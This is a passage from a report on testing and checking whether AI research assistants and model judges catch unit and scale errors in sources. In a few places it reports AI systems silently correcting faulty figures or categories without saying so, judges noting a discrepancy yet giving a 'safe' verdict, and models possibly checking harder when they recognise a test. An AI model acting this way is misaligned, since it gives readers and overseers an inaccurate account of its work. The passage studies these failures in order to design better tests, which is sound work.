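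The main score is the share of faulty records a judge flags minus the share of their correct counterparts it flags, so a judge that flags everything scores zero. When judges saw only the agent's final answer, they flagged 56 per cent of the correct records and could not tell them from the faulty ones. When they saw the full record, including the hospital system's responses, they scored 0.75 on average.

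| Planted error | Cases | Caught by judges with the full record, on average | Caught by a rule-based program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right number, wrong unit | 60 | 99% | 30% |
| Dose multiplied or divided by ten | 18 | 93% | 100% |
| Agent misreports a value from the record | 60 | 49% | 70% |

Wrong doses and units were among the easier errors to catch. In the unit errors, the number stayed the same but its unit changed, for example from milliequivalents (a measure of the charge a drug's ions carry) to milligrams. The judges caught nearly all of these, while the program caught fewer than a third.

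The exception was MedGemma 27B, a version of Google's Gemma 3 27B with extra medical training, which missed four of the nine tenfold overdoses. The other five judges, including the ordinary Gemma 3, missed none. Nine cases are too few for a precise rate, but they show that medical training does not guarantee that a model will notice a wrong dose. Recognising a wrong dose was also easier for these judges than it would be for a reader of an isolated figure, because they could compare the agent's actions with the task and the patient's record.

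The agent's misreported values were the hardest errors to catch. Ghafouri read 40 explanations that judges had given for calling a record safe. In nine of them, the judge had noted that the reported value contradicted the record. A hospital that looked only at the verdicts would not know that the judge had found a discrepancy.

Letting judges read the agent's own reasoning also lowered their score on misreported values by 0.18. Nurses run a similar risk in a primed check. A model that checks a research assistant's figures may do better if it is given the sources and the result but not the assistant's explanation.

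### When nothing in the document looks wrong

Most of the numerical errors in these tests conflict with something else the checker can see, such as another number in the paper or the patient's record. A wrong figure inherited from a source may not conflict with anything in the document. The misprinted surface area that Gemini 2.5 Pro caught is closer to an inherited error than most of the planted errors are, because the model had to notice that one material's value was very different from the others, but those other values were in the same paper.

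When a document contains no such values, they have to come from other documents. *No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value* (2026) describes a test of this approach on an artificial collection of scientific measurements, in which 15 per cent of the records were wrong. The system compared values with physical limits and with other reports on the same material, and also used a model-based audit. Together, these checks caught every unit and scale error and 81 per cent of errors of all kinds, and 85 per cent of their flags were right. Comparing reports alone caught only 58 per cent of errors, but 98 per cent of its flags were right.

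Real sources are unlikely to be as easy to cross-check as this artificial collection, which had several reports on many of the materials. A town's water use may appear in only one document, or in several that copied it from the same place. Even in the artificial collection, the combined checks caught only 78 per cent of copied errors.

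## How should this ability be tested?

A research assistant may find a mislabelled figure in the only document on a town's water, with no other figure to contradict it and no instruction to look for errors. A test that reproduces this situation needs four features:

- The error is in the source, not in a summary of it.
- The request does not mention errors.
- The model has neither the right value nor other numbers from which to recalculate it.
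- The errors cover a range of sizes, well beyond a factor of ten.

Several other tests have some of these features. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (Alharbi, 2026) planted 145 errors in conference papers and had two open models review them. *RADAR* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) planted implausible entries in data tables, such as a $10,000 fare for a short taxi ride, and asked for a calculation. *Beyond Blind Compliance* (Zhou, Wu and Chang, 2026) asked questions about images of documents, and many of the questions rested on a false premise. *AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) altered one response from an agent's tools, for example by replacing India's current population with the 2011 census figure.

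| Test | Error in the source | Told to look | Right value withheld | Size of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Yes | No | Yes | Up to tenfold |
| Yang and colleagues, number typos | Yes | No | No, the article names the right option | Tenfold, for example |
| Pan and colleagues | No, in the user's message | In one version | Yes | Not graded, 200-fold in one case |
| Mazumder and Lia | Yes, in a tool's response | No | Yes | Not graded |
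| Zubeldia and colleagues | Yes | In one version | Rarely | From a second decimal place upwards |
| Alharbi | Yes | In one version | No | Not graded, 2.25 to 2.5 in one case |
| Gu and colleagues | Yes | Yes | In about half of cases | Not graded |
| *FinVerBench* | Yes | Yes | No, totals remain | From under 1% to over 20% |
| Xi and colleagues; Son and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Varies | Not graded |
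| Zhou and colleagues | Mostly in the question | In one version | No, the image usually shows it | Not graded |
| Zhang | No, in a summary | Yes | No | Tenfold or more for scale errors |

Wu and colleagues' test has the first three features, but its largest errors are tenfold. Pan and colleagues included a 200-fold error, but they put the wrong numbers in the user's message and did not use graded error sizes. No published test seems to put thousandfold errors or wrong unit labels in a source and then give the model an ordinary writing task.

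### Preparing the documents

To fill this gap, testers could start with 200 real documents, such as reports from utilities and government agencies, each containing a figure they have verified against original records. They need the original records because a compilation may contain errors of its own. *Epistemic Constitutionalism* (2026) describes an appendix in which Claude Sonnet had invented identifiers and given wrong counts. A redraft by Claude Opus seemed to fix this, but its checks relied on derived documents, including the project's lab book. When researchers later extracted the data from the original log files, they found errors in the redraft too.

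The testers then make an altered copy of each document for each of five factors, changing either the unit label or the number:

| Factor | Log error (size) | Original | Label changed | Number changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | 0.34 | 500 kilograms | 500 pounds | 227 kilograms |
| 10 | 1 | 85 centimetres | 85 millimetres | 8.5 centimetres |
| 60 | 1.78 | 169 litres per second | 169 litres per minute | 2.8 litres per second |
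| 1,000 | 3 | 5,097,946 cubic metres | 5,097,946 litres | 5,098 cubic metres |
| 1,000,000 | 6 | 300 kilowatt-hours | 300 gigawatt-hours | 300,000,000 kilowatt-hours |

Both kinds of change produce the same wrong quantity, but a model may be better at spotting one than the other. *INVAR-Agri* (2026), which trained a model to find discrepancies in translated farm machinery manuals, reports that the model mostly learned to spot the kinds of change it had seen in training, and learned less about comparing numbers and units in general. Half the errors should make the figure too large and half too small, because models tend to underestimate large numbers, which may make errors in one direction easier to catch.

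The testers also have to remove or rescale any other number that would give the answer away, such as consumption per person. But they should leave the town's population, since a careful reader could use it to notice the error. A few people who have not seen the original can then try to find each error. If none of them can find a thousandfold error, a model's failure to find it is weak evidence that the model checks poorly. They will probably miss most errors of a factor of 2.2, which help show how large an error must be to get noticed.

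The test also needs true figures, to measure false alarms. Some should be unaltered, and others should be the same quantities written differently, such as 5.1 billion litres for 5.1 million cubic metres. The rewritten figures are needed because a checker may react to any edit, whether or not it introduces an error. In *INVAR-Agri*, a rule-based program caught every planted number and unit error and raised alerts on only 0.8 per cent of unedited passages. But it flagged 38 per cent of edits that left the meaning unchanged, including every added thousands separator.

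The remaining controls should be figures that are surprising but true, because otherwise a model could score well by doubting everything unusual. For example, Iceland uses about 50,000 kWh of electricity per resident each year, more than ten times as much as Britain, largely because of its aluminium smelters. Venezuelan prices just after the 2021 currency reform, which removed six zeros from the currency, would serve as a control for millionfold differences.

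### Two versions of the request

The main request should ask for ordinary work: "Write a 300-word briefing for the council on the town's water supply. Include total consumption last year, and cite the attached report." Asking for the consumption figure makes it harder for the model to leave it out. The second version adds one sentence: "Check that the report's figures are plausible before you use them."

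The test needs versions with and without an instruction to check for errors, because the effect of that instruction is hard to predict. Zhou and colleagues found that telling GPT-5 to verify the task before starting raised its detection of flawed tasks from 15 to 84 per cent. In *Mis-prompt* (2025), GPT-4o noticed 44 per cent of errors in users' questions without instructions and 82 per cent when told to reason step by step and check for mistakes first. Alharbi's two models improved only from 12 to 22 per cent. Instructions to verify can also make models reject valid tasks, which Zhou and colleagues reduced by telling models to verify only if needed.

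### Scoring the answers

A program can find the figure in each answer, convert its unit and compare it with the planted value and the true one. A grader then reads whether the answer questions that figure. Together they sort answers into five outcomes:

- **Repeated silently:** the answer gives the planted value without comment.
- **Corrected silently:** the answer gives a different value without mentioning the change.
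- **Flagged:** the answer says that this particular figure looks wrong.
- **Flagged and traced:** the answer also identifies the cause, such as litres written for cubic metres.
- **False flag:** the answer questions a true figure.

A general warning that sources may contain errors does not count as a flag. If an answer leaves out the figure, testers should count that separately, since the omission may have nothing to do with the error.

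Silent correction needs its own category because it is neither a plain success nor a plain failure. Gu and colleagues scored only the final answer, so a model that silently repaired the table got full marks. The reader gets a better number, but the source stays wrong for the next person who uses it, and a later faithfulness check might mark the corrected figure as a mistake and restore the wrong one. Some silent corrections are also wrong, so the program should record the log error of the value in the answer.

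Silent repairs are common enough to affect the results. Rovai and Rovai (2026), in *One Scale, Four Texts*, gave models published rules for grading diabetic eye disease. Under some of these rules, some eyes fit no category or more than one, and the models could answer "none" or "several". On 27 cases with overlapping categories, Claude Haiku 4.5 without extended reasoning silently picked a single category 25 times, even when told to apply the text exactly as written. Claude Opus 5.5, with reasoning, did so six times, and 13 times when the prompt instead described it as an experienced grader. The sample is small, but it suggests that telling a model it is an expert can lead it to make more silent repairs. Both versions of the request should therefore describe the model's role the same way.

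Tests should also give a separate score for tracing an error to its cause. The trained checker in *INVAR-Agri* quoted the right values in only 39 to 74 per cent of the unit errors it flagged. Zhou and colleagues divide correct diagnoses by all flawed tasks, not just those the model detected. This is the better measure, because a model that detects only ten of a hundred errors and explains nine of them would otherwise score 90 per cent. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026), a study of agents whose tools fail, also separates detecting a fault from recovering from it, and compares detection with a baseline in which nothing is wrong.

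### Plotting detection against log error

The main result is a graph with the size of the log error, *x*, along the bottom and the share of figures flagged up the side. Unaltered figures go at zero, so the curve starts at the false-flag rate. A suitable curve is:

$$P(\text{flag}) = f + \frac{c-f}{1+e^{-k(x-m)}}$$

Here *f* is roughly the false-flag rate, *c* is the ceiling that detection approaches for huge errors, *m* is the error size at which detection is halfway between *f* and *c*, and *k* is the steepness. With *f* at 0.02, *c* at 0.5, *m* at 2 and *k* at 2, a model flags 8 per cent of tenfold errors, 44 per cent of thousandfold errors and 50 per cent of millionfold errors.

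This model probably isn't checking about half the time, since any check would catch a millionfold error. If the ceiling rises to nearly 1 when the request asks for a check, the model could have caught these errors but didn't check without being asked. If the ceiling is high but *m* is 4, the model checks but its estimates are poor. These faults need different remedies, and a single detection rate would not distinguish them.

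A second graph can show the gap between the planted value and the model's own estimate, which the testers get by asking for the figure in a separate session without the document. Wu and colleagues compared documents with models' own answers in this way. Suppose a town uses 5.1 billion litres, the document gives 5.1 million and the model's estimate is 51 million. The document is wrong by a factor of 1,000, a log error of size 3, but it differs from the model's estimate by only a factor of ten, so the comparison gives little sign of the error.

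Both graphs need the false-flag rates beside them. In *When Verification Fails*, Liu, Rao and colleagues (2026) found that instructing Gemini 3 Flash to be stricter or more lenient moved it along a single curve, on which catching more false claims meant rejecting more true ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 lay on the same curve. A model that flags more errors than another may therefore just be flagging more claims overall, including correct ones.

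### How many documents?

Suppose the true detection rates are 80 per cent in one arm and 90 per cent in the other. To have an 80 per cent chance of finding this difference (the test's power), with a 5 per cent risk of announcing a difference when there is none, each arm needs:

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[\,0.8(0.2)+0.9(0.1)\,]}{(0.9-0.8)^2} \approx 196$$

With about 200 documents for each of five sizes of error, the test has 1,000 altered documents and needs 2,000 answers per model across the two requests. If half the changes are to labels and half to numbers, each type has only 100 documents at each size, enough to distinguish a detection rate of 80 per cent from one of about 93 per cent. Zubeldia and colleagues had only about 45 numerical errors in astrophysics, so their estimate of Claude Opus 4.7's detection rate had a margin of error of 12 percentage points either way.

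Using the same documents in both arms can reduce the number needed, because only documents with different results in the two arms help measure the difference. Rovai and Rovai used McNemar's test, which compares paired results in this way. The test needs about 80 documents if the stronger arm catches every error the weaker arm catches, but still needs about 200 if the results in the two arms are unrelated. Running a model many times on one document is not a substitute for more documents. Alharbi generated 9,900 reviews but treated the 145 errors as the units of analysis.

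Measuring the false-flag rate takes more figures. If a model flags none of 200 true figures, its false-flag rate could be as high as 1.5 per cent. If one figure in 500 is wrong, that rate would produce seven or eight false flags for each real error. Assuming the model catches 90 per cent of errors, testers would need about 1,700 true figures with no false flags to show that at least half of its flags would be right. Each briefing can supply several true figures, although figures from the same document are not fully independent.

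### What could distort the results?

Famous errors, such as the Cerrillos figure and the black spatula study, are poor test items because a model may have read the corrections and remember them. Zubeldia and colleagues used papers posted after the knowledge cut-off of every model they tested. This helps, but Xi and colleagues point out that a stated cut-off usually covers only the first stage of training, and companies do not guarantee that later stages used nothing newer. Testers can also ask the model for each figure without showing it the document, and set aside any figure it already knows. They should keep most of the altered documents private and limit searches to a fixed collection so that the model cannot find the original online.

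Planted errors may also differ from natural ones. If a model writes them, as in Yang and colleagues' test, they may carry its style. A program that changes only a number or a label avoids this problem, but the task can still be too easy if the error is always in the most prominent figure. Liu and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Flash rejected 87 per cent of false claims about charts when the most obvious part was wrong, but 61 per cent when that part was right and another part was wrong. The test should therefore put some wrong figures in footnotes and some wrong units in column headings.

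A smaller set of natural errors, taken from documents that their publishers later corrected, would show whether the results for planted errors also hold for natural ones. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) combined both approaches, using mistakes that models had made and flaws that models had inserted on request and experts had reviewed. Natural documents may also contain unlisted errors, so an expert should review flags that appear to be false, as Son and colleagues recommend.

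A short document with one absurd number looks like a test, and a model that recognises it as one may check more carefully than usual. To make the test harder to recognise, testers can put the document among several others in a longer job and plant no error in most jobs. They can also use Mazumder and Lia's method of recording an agent doing a real task, then replaying the task with one tool response changed. In a separate session, they can ask the model to sort test requests from real ones. If it does no better than chance, awareness of the test is unlikely to explain the results.

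Finally, a grader that trusts the label "litres" might mark a correct flag as a mistake. The grader should therefore receive the true value, the planted value and the cause, so that it only has to check the answer against that record. Zubeldia and colleagues gave the error records to three judges from different companies, and all three agreed in 93.5 per cent of cases. They could still have been wrong together, because models from different companies often make the same errors, so people need to grade a sample as well.

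Grading errors also increase the number of documents needed. Zhou and colleagues found that GPT-4o's grading matched human labels on 86 per cent of verdicts about whether a model had rejected a flawed task. If a grader reverses 14 per cent of verdicts at random, true detection rates of 80 and 90 per cent appear as about 72 and 79 per cent. Telling those apart takes about 560 documents per arm instead of 200, so improving the grader may cost less than preparing more documents.

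## Which checks would stop these errors before they spread?

Until someone runs such a test, people who use research assistants should assume that an assistant will sometimes copy a wrong figure without flagging it. No single check catches every kind of error, but several easy checks, done in the right order, could stop many errors before publication.

| Step | Errors it catches | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
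| Record the number, its unit, the source's exact wording and what it measures | Missing units, and confusions such as water withdrawal for consumption | Tested on a research assistant, but only as part of a larger system |
| Convert units in code, never in the model's prose | Conversions skipped or done twice | Tested in the same system |
| Test the dimensions | Dimension errors | Borrowed from programming, with one test on pairs of sentences |
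| Write down an estimate before seeing the figure | Scale errors in the source | Borrowed from the teaching of estimation and from nursing |
| Compare with a source of separate origin | Scale errors, and some smaller ones | Borrowed from official statistics, with one test on artificial data |
| Send large disagreements to a person | False alarms, and errors with an unclear cause | Tested on AI fact-checking, but not on wrong units |
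| Send corrections to everyone who reused the figure | Errors that got past the other steps | One real case |

No published study seems to have tested the whole series on research assistants.

### Checking an invented figure

In this invented example, an assistant is writing a briefing on household waste in a town of 120,000 people. The council's annual report gives last year's total as 54,000,000 in a column headed "tonnes". The column is actually in kilograms, so the figure as labelled is a thousand times too large.

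The assistant first records the number, the unit, where it found the unit (the column heading) and the wording of the row, "household waste collected". It also notes that the total excludes business waste. The later steps depend on this record, although it doesn't expose the error. If the table gave no unit, as with the water utility's reply about Cerrillos, the assistant would record "unit not stated", which is reason enough to ask the publisher.

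Code then converts the total to kilograms per person per day and gets 1,233. Most people would stop to question that number, but an assistant told only to convert may carry on. The dimension test passes because tonnes and kilograms both measure mass.

The estimate comes from a separate session, in which the model is given the question but not the report. If the model guesses that each person throws away 1.2 kilograms a day, the town's total is about 52,600 tonnes a year. The printed figure is 1,027 times that, a gap of 3.01 powers of ten.

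The company that burns the town's waste weighs every lorry, and its accounts show 49,800 tonnes. If the council's figure of 54,000,000 is in kilograms, it equals 54,000 tonnes, which is only 8 per cent higher, and recycling that never reaches the incinerator could explain the difference. A regional database that also listed exactly 54,000,000 tonnes would not support the council's figure. Separate measurements seldom agree to the last digit, so an exact match suggests that one publisher copied the other.

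Finally, a person writes to the council with both figures and asks which unit the column uses. The procedure needs a rule for cases where nobody answers, since the Chilean utility never replied when Hao's colleague asked the right question. The briefing could use the incinerator's figure, or give the council's figure and explain the doubt. It should not include a ratio calculated from the doubtful number.

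### Conversions in the dark matter repository

The best real example of recording and converting figures is AxionLimits, a public repository that tracks more than 600 limits from searches for dark matter, the unseen matter that astronomers infer from its gravity. An experiment that searches for a dark matter particle and finds nothing produces a *limit*, which is the strongest interaction with ordinary matter (the *coupling*) that a particle of a given mass could have without being detected. A single volunteer does most of the work on the repository.

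*Towards LLM-Powered Automation of a Dark Matter Constraint Repository* (Yuan and Ramanathan, 2026) describes a system that finds new papers, extracts their limits with a language model and proposes additions to the repository. Most limits appear only as curves on graphs. Depending on the paper, the vertical axis may show the coupling, its square, its inverse or a decay rate, so the system has to convert them all to one standard quantity.

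In an early version, the model could convert values as it read them, and the code that followed could convert them too. One paper plotted the square of a coupling. Sometimes the model and the code both took the square root, and sometimes neither did. Suppose the coupling is 10<sup>−8</sup>, so the graph shows 10<sup>−16</sup>:

| Square roots taken | Result | Log error |
|---|---|---|
| One | 10<sup>−8</sup> | 0 |
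| None | 10<sup>−16</sup> | −8 |
| Two | 10<sup>−4</sup> | +4 |

Yuan and Ramanathan put the error from skipping the square root and the error from taking it twice at about eight powers of ten each. On any one curve, though, skipping the root causes an error of twice as many powers of ten as taking it twice. The model had read the graph correctly in both cases.

Three rules fixed this conversion error. The model must return the values exactly as plotted and name the quantity on the axis. Only the code converts values, using one reviewed list of conversions. Before converting, the code checks that the values are a plausible size for the named quantity. For example, the square of a small coupling is far smaller than the coupling itself, so if values labelled as squares are too large, the code does not take the square root.

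With these rules, the limit from the paper that plotted squares came within 0.04 powers of ten (about 10 per cent) of the volunteer's own reading. Of the three papers that triggered the size check, two ended up within 0.2 powers of ten, and the third was still off by 3.4 because of a separate reading mistake. The study gives no total for the conversion errors the rules removed, and some large discrepancies remained, including a median of seven powers of ten for one rare type of coupling with only two papers.

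The system flagged 20 of 329 papers for human review because the list had no conversion for a quantity. The system had to match the whole description of each quantity, because an earlier version looked for familiar symbols and mistook a product of two couplings for one of the couplings. Automatic checks of all kinds rejected or demoted readings from 50 papers, but nobody has counted how many of those readings were correct.

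A newer version of the system gives the model, Claude Fable 5, a set of tools and lets it choose how to read each paper and convert the values. On the 248 papers that allow a direct comparison, this agent recovered 54.8 per cent of the curves, while the fixed procedure, also using Fable 5, recovered 21.0 per cent. A curve counted as recovered if it covered nearly the same range of masses as the volunteer's version and at least 90 per cent of the compared values were within a factor of two of the volunteer's. For one paper, the agent used the paper's own equation to convert a decay rate into a coupling, whereas the fixed procedure output the equation but left the values unconverted.

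The agent could write and run code for its conversions, so this result suggests that a strong model can write the conversion code itself. It doesn't support converting in prose, which is how Mistral Small 4 turned 3,630 centimetres into 3,630 metres. It is unclear how much of the agent's lead comes from better conversions, because the agent also read the graphs better.

Checking for agreement with the volunteer's curves can also miss errors. The scoring program converts both curves with the same list of factors before comparing them, so an error in any factor cancels out, as in the Italian water survey.

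### Unit types in programming languages

Some programming languages can treat a unit as part of a number's *type*, the label that determines what a program may do with a value. The program can multiply litres per second by seconds to get litres, but it cannot add metres to feet until the programmer writes a conversion. A checker reads the code before the program runs and rejects any line where the units clash.

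Many programs would benefit from such a check. *A Calculus for Units of Measure with Conversion* (Allen, 2026) cites a survey that found unit inconsistencies in 11 per cent of 213 open-source robotics systems. Another checker found an equation in a widely used weather model that converted grams to micrograms by multiplying by 10<sup>−6</sup> instead of 10<sup>6</sup>. A test of dimensions alone would miss this log error of −12.

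Conversion factors can be wrong, so Allen also describes a checker that looks for contradictions among them. Suppose a programmer declares that a yard is 3 feet, that a foot is 0.3048 metres and, by a typing mistake, that a yard is 0.9 metres. Converting yards to metres through feet gives 0.9144 rather than 0.9, so the checker rejects the set. If the programmer had declared only that a yard is 0.9 metres, the checker would have accepted the mistake because no other declaration contradicted it.

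Unit types cannot detect a wrong label in a source for the same reason. A program that calculates the Cerrillos ratio would give the town's figure the type "litre" and find no mismatch. Allen also has a procedure that can certify that no mistake in a conversion factor could change a program's answer. The Cerrillos program would pass, since it can do the whole calculation in litres and seconds without converting anything, but its answer would still be a thousand times too large.

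Software is also poor at finding quantities in ordinary sentences. In Zhang's test of scientific summaries, a program that extracted quantities and compared them using Pint, a software library for handling units, had an F1 score of 0.548 on dimension errors. GPT-5.5 scored 0.975 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 1.000. So it makes sense for a model to find each quantity and record its unit, and for software to do the arithmetic.

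### How many alarms would there be?

Suppose an assistant collects 400 figures and 1 per cent of them are wrong. The checks catch 90 per cent of the wrong figures and also flag 5 per cent of the correct ones:

$$\text{true alarms} = 400 \times 0.01 \times 0.90 = 3.6$$

$$\text{false alarms} = 400 \times 0.99 \times 0.05 = 19.8$$

Only 15 per cent of the alarms are real. Investigating them all at ten minutes each takes nearly four hours, or 65 minutes for each real error. If only one figure in 500 is wrong, there are about 28 false alarms for each real one.

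Ranking the alarms by the gap between the figure and the estimate saves most of this work. Suppose the estimates have a spread of 0.5 powers of ten, and that four-fifths of the wrong figures are off by a factor of a thousand and the rest by a factor of ten. Flagging every figure that differs from its estimate by a factor of more than 9.5 then produces the numbers above. Raising that limit removes false alarms much faster than real ones:

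| Flag gaps larger than | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.5-fold | 3.6 | 19.8 | 15% |
| 32-fold | 3.3 | 1.1 | 76% |
| 100-fold | 3.1 | 0.03 | 99% |

Someone with time to investigate only the five largest gaps would find nearly all the thousandfold errors. But with a 32-fold limit, the checks catch 16 per cent of the tenfold errors, down from 52 per cent.

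The table also depends on good estimates. If the spread of those estimates is 1, the 100-fold limit produces 18 false alarms instead of 0.03. Correct but unusual figures, such as Iceland's electricity use, would cause more false alarms.

Another way to save work is to check only the figures that a conclusion depends on. If there are 40 of these among the 400, and they are wrong as often as the rest, the original checks produce 0.36 true alarms and 1.98 false ones. That is only about 23 minutes of work, but still only 15 per cent of the alarms are real, and nine-tenths of the wrong figures go unchecked. This may be acceptable for a briefing that nobody will reuse, but it is riskier for a table of data, because a conclusion in one report can depend on a figure that was only background in another.

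Statistical offices also reserve manual checks for the errors that matter most. *Data editing* (Hoogland, van der Loo and colleagues, 2011), a guide for Statistics Netherlands, recommends that specialists examine only records likely to contain errors large enough to affect the published total, while software edits the rest.

### Choosing a second checker

A second checker could be the same model, a different model, a piece of software or a person. Running the same model again is the easiest option but seems to add the least. Yuan and Ramanathan had Claude Opus 4.8 read 30 difficult papers three times and combined the readings. This tripled the cost and improved the result by only 0.003 powers of ten.

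A second review by a different model can find more errors than a second review by the same model, though it is less clear why. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested reviewers on 150 errors planted in code, tutorials and presentation scripts. Two reviews in fresh sessions by Claude Opus 4.6, which had apparently generated the material, found 42.7 per cent of the errors. One review by Opus 4.6 and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7 per cent. But this mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so GPT-5.4 may simply have been the better reviewer. As the second reviewer, Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller model, did no better than Opus 4.6. Combining different models also helped in Litvak's test, where each general-purpose model cost no more than 40 cents per paper.

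The mistakes that models share limit this benefit, and *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that they share more when they are accurate or come from the same developer. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how much this matters. If two checkers miss shares *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub> of the wrong figures, and their misses have a correlation of *ρ*, the share that both miss is:

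$$p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

Gorbett and colleagues read true-or-false judgements from the internal activity of 15 open models. With one method of reading them, the errors had an average correlation of 0.36 for models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. Applying these correlations to a first checker that misses 10 per cent of wrong figures gives:

| Second checker | Misses on its own | Correlation | Both miss |
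|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated errors | 10% | 0 | 1.0% |
| Same family | 10% | 0.36 | 4.2% |
| Different family | 10% | 0.26 | 3.3% |
| Same family, more accurate | 5% | 0.36 | 2.9% |

Halving the number of errors the second checker misses helps more than choosing a checker from another model family. Two models from the same family both accepted 9.8 per cent of false claims, compared with 8.9 per cent for two models from different families. With another method of reading the judgements, mixed pairs did slightly worse than same-family pairs. When choosing a second model, accuracy therefore matters more than having a different developer.

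The second model's inputs probably matter more than its developer. Two excellent models given the same heading, "tonnes", can both accept the incorrect figure of 54,000,000 tonnes. One of them should get only the question, or a source that did not copy the council's figure.

Gorbett and colleagues also describe a test that doesn't require the checker to know the correct answer. The checker asks the model separately whether the town collects more than a million tonnes a year and whether it collects a million or less. If the model says yes to both, one answer must be wrong. But a model that gets both answers wrong passes the test, so consistent answers are not evidence that the figure is right.

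Software applies the same rule every time and does not share the models' systematic errors, but someone has to write the rule and can get it wrong. One Dutch rule was supposed to compare a firm's sales per employee with the median sales per employee of similar firms, but its documented formula divided their median sales by their median number of employees. In a three-firm example from Hoogland and colleagues, the two calculations differ by a factor of a million.

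A person can telephone the publisher, which the other checks usually can't do. But people are not reliable at judging a model's work from the screen. In *EduPanel* (2026), a study of AI ratings of teaching videos, experts caught 44 per cent of planted errors and objected to 10 per cent of correct ratings. At that rate, a person would confirm 1.6 of the 3.6 real errors among the 23.4 alarms above and dismiss the other two. This is probably too pessimistic for units, because rating a video is more subjective than reading a table.

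### What should the person see?

*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022) found that people noticed more problems when they could read a model's critiques, and Recchia and colleagues put the gain at about 50 per cent for summaries. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024) found that models caught substantially more planted bugs in code than paid human reviewers did. Both results concern finding errors, whereas a person who receives a model's warning has to decide whether it is right.

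Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, studied that task with 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models. An AI fact-checker judged 87.7 per cent of them correctly, compared with 80.6 per cent for the majority verdict of several people. But people did better than the AI on the 280 sentences where it was least confident. Sending only those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3 per cent, and also showing those people the search results and quotations the AI had found raised it to 91.3 per cent.

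Showing people the AI's verdict together with its reasoning made them more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, with no overall benefit. Showing people only the evidence raised their accuracy from 71.3 to 79.3 per cent when the AI was right and did not measurably reduce it when the AI was wrong. After people had more practice, the evidence no longer helped, and showing everything, including the verdict and the AI's confidence, made them less accurate than when they worked alone.

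Other experiments found similar weaknesses in human review. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found that seeing a model's two most likely answers raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points when the model was right, but not significantly when it was wrong. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which people researched GPT-4's answers online and became more confident in them even when the answers were wrong. In another study from the same paper, reading arguments for both possible answers made people more accurate when GPT-4 was wrong, but not overall.

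For the waste figure, the message to the person should show the column heading, the row, the estimate with its inputs and the incinerator's total. It could also explain what would follow if the unit were tonnes and what would follow if it were kilograms. It should leave out the model's conclusion that the council made a mistake, at least until the person has reached their own.

### Blocking a figure or only warning about it

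The case for blocking is that people often ignore warnings. Nurses overrode about four-fifths of the soft limits on infusion pumps. The experts in *EduPanel* changed their own ratings in only 21 per cent of cases where the AI's rating was wrong, hardly more than the 17 per cent of cases where it was right. Errors also spread quickly once in print, as the Cerrillos ratio did.

However, a system that blocked every figure that raised an alarm in the example would hold up about 20 correct figures for every 400. The most surprising true figures, which are often the most newsworthy, would take longest to clear. A writer with a deadline might also delete a blocked figure or reword the sentence until the system accepts it, and then nobody would investigate the figure.

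The dark matter system is an extreme case of blocking. Nothing enters the repository without an expert's approval, and Yuan and Ramanathan have deliberately merged none of its proposals into the main repository. This has kept out its correct limits as well as its errors.

Statistics Netherlands calls a rule *hard* if only an error can break it and *soft* if a correct value might break it. An amount of energy given in kilowatts breaks a hard rule. A figure far from an estimate breaks only a soft rule, because it may be unusual but correct.

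It seems reasonable to block figures that break hard rules or differ from a well-tested estimate by more than a factor of 100. If the estimates have a spread of 0.5, the factor-of-100 limit would wrongly block about one correct figure in every 40 reports of this size. With a spread of 1, it would wrongly block 18 in each report, so nobody should use such a limit before measuring how accurate the estimates are. Smaller gaps should trigger a warning that stays attached to the figure when someone copies it. A named person should be able to release a blocked figure after recording why it is right.

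### Checking when writing or when adding to a database

A writer who has just found a figure still has the source open, so they can see the heading and footnotes, and they know what the figure is for. Correcting it takes almost no work because nobody has copied it yet. But a writer usually has only one or two figures to compare it with, and everyone who uses it later has to check it again. If 50 writers check the same correct figure and each has a 5 per cent chance of flagging it, together they will raise 2.5 false alarms on average.

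One check on a shared database serves all its users, and the database holds many similar figures to compare. Dutch statisticians use such comparisons to find "thousand-errors", which occur when a firm reports its sales in euros on a form that asks for thousands of euros. Hoogland and colleagues explain that the software compares the firm's sales with its most recent report from the previous six periods. If the new figure is more than 300 times the earlier one, the software divides it by 1,000. The limit is 300 so that the rule still works when a firm's real sales have fallen by almost 70 per cent. For a new firm, the software looks for sales more than 100 times the median of similar firms.

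In one example, a firm reported 4,084,391 when the earlier figure was 4,040, and the software changed it to 4,084. A check of the form's arithmetic would have missed the error because every amount was a thousand times too large, so the total was still the sum of its parts. *Algorithms for correcting sign errors and rounding errors in business survey data* notes that unit errors affect every financial figure on a form but break few consistency rules.

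The method needs earlier figures that someone has already checked. The sales rule also flags only figures that are too large. The Cerrillos figure was too small for its label, so a database with the same rule would have accepted it.

Automatic correction is riskier outside surveys because the causes of errors are less predictable there. The dark matter system can restore a missing power of ten, but it doesn't do so when it is unclear which quantity the axis shows, because a squared coupling can look like a coupling in the wrong unit. Statistics Netherlands works out corrections for another survey in one step and applies them in the next, which leaves a record of every change.

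By the time a figure reaches a database, the footnote that explains it may be gone and several reports may already have used it. It therefore makes sense for the writer to confirm what the source measured when taking the figure from it. A second check makes sense at the database, where it is easiest to notice a figure that is unlike related entries.

### Correcting the copies

If the council confirms that its waste table was in kilograms, correcting the table will not correct the reports that used it, so somebody has to know which reports those are. A database can keep a list of everyone who downloads a figure, and each report can store a link to the source so that software can check for changes later.

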